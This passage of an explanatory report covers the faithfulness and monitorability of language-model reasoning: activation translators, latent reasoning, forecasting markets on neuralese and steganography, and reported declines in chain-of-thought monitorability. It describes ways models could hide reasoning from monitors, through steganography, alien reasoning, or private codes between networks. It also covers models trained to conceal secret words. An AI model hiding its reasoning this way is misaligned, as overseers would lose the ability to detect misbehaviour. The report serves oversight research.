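The researchers call this advantage privileged access. But the older Llama 3 8B described Llama 3.1 8B about as well as Llama 3.1 8B described itself, so the advantage seems to come from similar internal representations and not strictly from being the same model. Even when a model describes itself, the explainer is a retrained copy, while the model it describes stays fixed.

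The descriptions are also rough. For individual features, predictions based on them correlated only about 0.45 with actual activity, and predictions based on the reference descriptions did no better, at 0.43. A model trained on such references can also learn their mistakes.

### Translators for latent reasoning

Translation would matter most for models that feed activations back into the network instead of writing words. According to *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026), training for one such model, Coconut, gradually replaces written steps with latent ones. Schulz points out that a model that can use both forms could switch to words at chosen points and so act as its own interpreter.

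He also suggests using a separate translator. Developers could run it only when they needed to monitor something, so they would have no reason to make its output short. They could also train it apart from the reasoning model's tasks, which would avoid most rewards for hiding things. But they would still need to know that a translation was accurate and not just plausible.

Simple tools can already read single words from a model's activations. *MicroLens* (2026) describes asking Gemma-3-4B for the capital of the country where a celebrity was born. At the question mark, one such tool ranked "Canberra" first from layer 25 of 34 onwards, before the model had written "Australia" in its reasoning.

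A natural language autoencoder can produce longer descriptions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains that one copy of the model turns an activation into an English description, and another network tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. If the description leaves out something important, the rebuilt activation should be less accurate. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) notes that this lets researchers assess how much of the original state the text retains.

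*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) studied latent reasoning with probes instead of a text translator, on models with up to 8 billion parameters. Pushing the latent states along directions the probes found improved the models' reasoning without further training. This is evidence that the states contain meaningful steps, but a set of directions is much less informative than a readable account of the reasoning.

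### How to check a translation

Rebuilding the activation from its description is a useful check, but two networks trained together could develop a private code. The description might then read as ordinary English but encode the information in its word choice. A frozen paraphraser between the two networks would help, as it would between a reasoner and an answerer.

A translator may also describe the text the model has just read and ignore what the model is doing with it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls this objection text inversion. The concern is serious because natural language autoencoders begin their training on summaries of the preceding text. To test for it, the researchers gave the same prompt to three versions of one base model, each trained to hint at a different secret word without saying it. The translator produced three different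 answers, which could not have come from the text alone.

Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, translated the difference between each altered model's activations and the original model's. The translations revealed the secret word for most of the altered models, and training the translator further on such differences improved the results on models absent from its training data. But a secret word is an easy target, because researchers know what to look for and it takes only one word to state.

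Translations can also be incomplete or wrong. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) checks a translation by giving it to a separate frozen model, which has to answer questions without seeing the activation or the original text. This tests whether the translation contains correct information, but not whether the original model used that information.

Researchers have to intervene on a model's activations to test whether a translation gives the real causes of a decision. If an activation is translated as "refusing the loan because of the applicant's neighbourhood", they can remove the part that represents the neighbourhood and see whether the decision changes. They also need to check for causes missing from the translation, which is harder because they may not know what to remove. Current tools still need improvement, since the verbal descriptions that Karvonen and colleagues tried did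 not help to predict behaviour.

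## Forecasts of progress and of decline

There seems to be no public forecasting question about when a purely neural model will reason faithfully. Existing forecasts mostly concern the conditions for it, such as whether leading models will keep reasoning in text and whether people will be able to read that text. A model could meet both conditions for years and still give false accounts of how it reached its answers, so these forecasts are more useful for estimating when faithfulness might become impossible to check than when anyone might achieve it.

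### Schulz's markets

Schulz wanted to know how long developers could base a safety case, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, on monitoring. His October 2025 paper therefore came with seven questions on Manifold, a site where people bet play money and the price of a bet serves as a probability. Each question has a series of dates, six months apart, up to January 2030.

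Two of the questions are about whether some or all leading models will stop being reasoning models. Two are about whether at least one, or all, will use latent reasoning, called neuralese in the markets. The other three concern encoded reasoning, where the model writes text but a reader can't get the real reasoning from it. The model might drift into a language of its own, encode its reasoning in ordinary-looking text (steganography), or use normal words for concepts that human experts cannot follow (alien reasoning). A model counts as leading if it is widely seen as one of the best three to five and people use it for real work, publicly or inside a company.

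The table shows the latest available prices for four of these questions. The first two rows come from Manifold's *By what date will at least one SOTA reasoning model use neuralese?* and its companion question about all such models. The others come from *By what date will encoded reasoning via steganography be demonstrated* and the matching question on alien reasoning.

| Question | Price from | Traders | By Jan 2027 | By Jan 2028 | By Jan 2030 |
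|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one leading model uses latent reasoning | December 2025 | 7 | 38% | 54% | 87% |
| All leading reasoning models use it | December 2025 | 2 | 34% | 55% | 69% |
| Steganography demonstrated | May 2026 | 2 | 35% | 40% | 52% |
| Alien reasoning demonstrated | May 2026 | 2 | 24% | 26% | 34% |

All of these prices are very weak evidence, and they predate the September 2026 reports about GPT-6 Astra's design. By December 2025, traders had exchanged 372 mana on the first question, about a third of a new Manifold user's starting balance. In October, when the question had three traders, the price for January 2027 was 28%. Four more traders and 171 mana were enough to raise it by ten points.

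Some of the prices also contradict each other. If all leading reasoning models use latent reasoning, then at least one does, so "all" can never be more likely than "at least one". But in October 2025, the January 2027 price was 28% for "at least one" and 34% for "all", which had a single trader. By December the January 2027 prices were in the right order, but "all" was still one percentage point higher than "at least one" for January 2028. In a busy market, someone would have made an easy profit by correcting this.

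The price for steganography is also hard to interpret because it depends on whether anyone will demonstrate steganography, not only on whether it occurs. If there were a 70% chance that a leading model hid its reasoning this way and a 50% chance that researchers would then notice, the right price would be 35%. The right price would be the same if the chance of steganography were 35% and researchers were certain to notice it. A low price is therefore reassuring only if the tests for hidden reasoning are good.

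The rules for encoded reasoning are otherwise fairly strict. Removing the behaviour must make the model less capable. The behaviour also has to arise without a special prompt and without training for a demonstration. It must occur in "a significant percentage of cases", but the rules include no specific figure.

### Other questions about latent reasoning

A separate Manifold question, on whether the best model would be reasoning in latent space by 2026, attracted many more traders. The market's probability fell from 18% in April 2025, with 17 traders, to 13% in October, with 30, and 3% by mid-December, with 45. Manifold says its forecasts are on average within 4 percentage points of the true probability. That average covers the whole site, so it is better evidence of accuracy for a question like this one than for a question with two traders.

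One trader explained that they had replicated Coconut, the continuous-thought model, and found that it saved tokens but that each additional latent step made training take much more compute. Another bought 350 mana of "yes" after hearing a technical lead on Google's Gemini speak favourably about latent reasoning in a podcast. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* gives six arguments for expecting the transition and seven against. One argument for it is that forcing reasoning through text loses a lot of information. An opposing argument is that reasoning in natural language may be a strong local optimum, so developers would have to do a lot of training before an alternative did better.

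The creator of that question then opened a follow-up on Manifold with later dates. In April 2026 the follow-up had 16 traders and stood at 39% for January 2027, 57% for January 2028 and 65% for January 2029.

Another Manifold question, drawn from the near-future AI scenario *AI 2027*, is whether a leading model will think in neuralese instead of human language by the end of 2030. The market probability was 70% in February 2026, with 22 traders, down from 86% in November 2025, with 20 traders.

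### How the wording decides the answer

Looped models, which reuse the same blocks before producing each token, show how much these similar-sounding questions differ.

Schulz's definition requires that an activation be able to pass through part of the network "an arbitrary number of times" without becoming a token. Nanbeige4.2-3B runs its 22 blocks exactly twice, so a leading model built that way would probably not count. However, his examples of models that count include one that writes tokens while a connection feeds activations back into earlier layers. Read literally, this example describes Nanbeige, because the output of block 22 goes back to block 1. Schulz probably meant feedback from one token to the next, as in the Full-bandwidth transformer, but he didn't state this in the rules.

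The latent-space question is easier to satisfy because the model only has to process an internal state with the same weights at least once more before it writes a word. When a trader asked about the 2025 recurrent-depth model, the question's creator said that such recurrent blocks would count, even though the rules exclude work "within a single forward pass", which could be read as excluding loops.

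The answer to the question based on *AI 2027* depends on whether people can follow the model's thinking, not on its architecture. The question's creator would probably resolve it as "yes" even if the chain of thought had started as ordinary language and become unintelligible during training.

The table applies the three sets of rules to four designs, assuming in each case that a leading model used the design.

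| Design | Schulz's "at least one" | Latent-space question | *AI 2027* question |
|---|---|---|---|
| All blocks run twice, text readable | Probably no | Yes | No |
| Adjustable number of loops, text readable | Probably yes | Yes | Probably no |
| Final activations fed back along with each token | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Ordinary transformer, text no longer readable | No | No | Yes |

The two questions had almost identical prices for January 2027, at 38% and 39%, but Astra could cause them to resolve in opposite ways. In December 2026, draganover still described Astra's looping as only reported. If the report is right and Astra uses a small, fixed number of loops, Schulz's question would probably resolve as "no" for January 2027. The latent-space question would resolve as "yes" for the same date, as long as its creator considered Astra the best model at some point before then.

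Whoever resolves such questions may also have to rely on press reports. In a *Fortune* article about Astra's design, for example, Kahn (2026) mistakenly writes that a looped model's only output in natural language is its final answer. That would be true of a model that reasoned entirely in its activations, but looped models can also write out a chain of thought, and Raschka describes Astra as a reasoning model that does.

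### What the *AI 2027* scenario expected

Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027* in April 2025. In a passage quoted in the September 2026 blog post *Astra is hard to monitor*, the fictional company OpenBrain has thousands of AI systems doing research in March 2027. One of their breakthroughs adds "neuralese recurrence and memory" to the model's written chain of thought, so the model no longer has to pass everything through text.

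When the first report about Astra appeared, Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario, wrote that events were moving faster than it had described. He changed his mind after Pachocki's reply about the models' limited depth, and called Astra only a minor increase in hidden sequential computation. The scenario also describes recurrence with a memory, which is far from looping a few times.

The scenario's date is still three months away. Even then, the forecast will be hard to score, because the passage describes one course of events and gives no probability for this step. According to Kahn, Kokotajlo told Pachocki in September that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not, and urged him to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

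### What developers and the UK institute expect

OpenAI expects monitorability to keep declining as its models improve. In its safety documentation for Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, the company warns that if monitorability declines by a similar amount in later generations, it would probably soon have much less confidence in its ability to detect many kinds of misbehaviour. Micah Carroll, an OpenAI researcher, expects monitoring and control to become a major bottleneck for responsible development "quite soon".

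Pachocki also expects AI progress to be increasingly limited by how much confidence there is in monitoring, but he doesn't think the decline is inevitable. He hopes to improve chains of thought by learning how different training objectives interact, and to train monitors that can read a network's activations as well as its text, but he gives no date for either.

*Astra is hard to monitor* argues that if greater capability alone caused Astra's decline, monitoring of the chain of thought is unlikely to survive another year without active improvement and might not last six months. That would put its failure between March and September 2027. The post doesn't say how poor monitoring would have to become to count as a failure, so its author and OpenAI could disagree about whether it had failed.

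In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published its expectations for AI oversight in *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues. *Loss of Oversight* drew on 25 interviews with experts from AI companies, government, charities and universities. It covered auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. In a December follow-up, the institute found that some of the decline had come faster than it expected.

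### How the forecasts have done so far

The Brier score is a common way to score a probability. It is the squared difference between the forecast *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no":

score = (*p* − *o*)²

Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. The table includes one more question from another forecasting site, Metaculus' *By May 15, 2025, will there be a frontier reasoning model* (2025). The question was whether such a model would be publicly and unambiguously known to do much of its reasoning in something other than natural language.

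| Question | Forecast made | Forecasters | Probability | Score if "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, by May 2025 | March 2025 | 14 | 18% | 0.032 |
| Best model uses latent space, by 2026 | April 2025 | 17 | 18% | 0.032 |
| The same | December 2025 | 45 | 3% | 0.001 |
| Schulz, at least one, by January 2026 | October 2025 | 3 | 14% | 0.020 |
| Schulz, at least one, by July 2026 | December 2025 | 7 | 22% | 0.048 |
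| Schulz, steganography, by July 2026 | May 2026 | 2 | 32% | 0.102 |
| Schulz, alien reasoning, by July 2026 | May 2026 | 2 | 17% | 0.029 |

Metaculus resolved its question as "no". The other "no" answers are inferences from public evidence. The follow-up to the latent-space question would have resolved as "yes" for every date once the best model reasoned in latent space, but all its dates were still open in April 2026. The reports about Astra came only in September. That month OpenAI also found no sign that Astra could hide necessary reasoning in unrelated text, which makes an earlier demonstration in one of its models unlikely. Other companies' models could in principle have met the criteria without anyone noticing.

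These good scores are weak evidence of forecasting skill, because every outcome was "no", most of the deadlines were short, and several of the questions overlap. Someone who answered 1% to every question would have beaten all these forecasts without knowing anything about language models.

The forecasts of decline were right about its direction but often underestimated its speed. *Astra is hard to monitor* says that, as far as its author can tell, nobody predicted such a large drop in monitorability. The prediction markets could not have forecast it, because their questions didn't cover models that write readable text but need less of it.

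### A question that could be settled

Questions about decline can use existing estimates. The UK institute estimated that Astra's time horizon for maths without written reasoning was about 30 minutes. Forecasters could ask whether, before 2028, the institute will estimate a time horizon of more than two hours for a released model.

For latent reasoning, Sheffield and colleagues offer a version of opaque serial depth that developers can calculate before training begins. For a standard transformer, it is roughly

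depth = layers × (4 × log₂ width + log₂ text length + 17),

where width is how many numbers the network holds at each position, and both logarithms are rounded up. With 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens, the depth is 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. Running all the layers twice gives 10,320, while 1,000 latent steps give more than 5 million. No open chain-of-thought model they know of exceeds 17,000, so a question could ask whether a leading model will pass 100,000. That would avoid arguments about the word "arbitrary", although developers would have to disclose enough about their designs. It would not measure faithfulness, since the depth stays the same if the text becomes garbled.

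A question about faithfulness is harder to write because researchers have no agreed measure of it. It can still name a test, add a check that developers could not train for, and limit what the improvement may cost. Manifold's *Will top open-weight LLMs in 2025 reason opaquely?* went some way towards this by requiring results on two standard benchmarks, but its creator still had to use a good deal of judgement. A stricter question might read as follows:

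*Will a leading language model pass all of these tests by 1 January 2029?*

- An outside evaluator, named when the question opens, tests the three highest-ranked models whose developers provide the raw chain of thought. The network must do every step itself, without running code or using a solver.
- On new exam questions with the six kinds of cue that Chen and colleagues used, at least 95% of the chains behind cue-influenced answers give the cue as a reason, after correction for chance. When the cue made no difference, at most 5% of chains blame it.
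- The model reaches 90% and 10% on each of ten other kinds of influence, which the evaluator keeps secret until training is over.
- On new pairs of changed questions, the chains give readers at least 60% of the possible gain in predicting the model's answers. The evaluator uses only questions that the model answers the same way at least 95% of the time.
- The model's accuracy is within 2 percentage points of the same developer's most accurate model, and it costs at most 50% more to run.

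The question resolves as "yes" if one model passes every test and "no" if none does. If the evaluator never runs the tests, the question is void, because a "no" would wrongly suggest that models had been tested and failed. The evaluator also has to publish its judging instructions at the start, because Young found that disclosure rates depend heavily on how the judge scores the chains.

The limit on false blame prevents a model from passing by mentioning every cue it sees, as the model that Turpin and colleagues trained came close to doing. The prediction test is demanding, since the best explanations that Mayne and colleagues measured gave a gain of 36.5%. The limit on lost accuracy is realistic for some methods, since Hase and Potts's method usually lost only 1–2 points, but the limit would rule out some versions of LIFT.

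A "yes" would show that the text reports many influences and helps people predict what the model does, but not that it describes the computation. A model that adds numbers by one method and describes a different one could still pass. A question could test for this once researchers agreed on a reliable way to compare the text with the network's internal steps.
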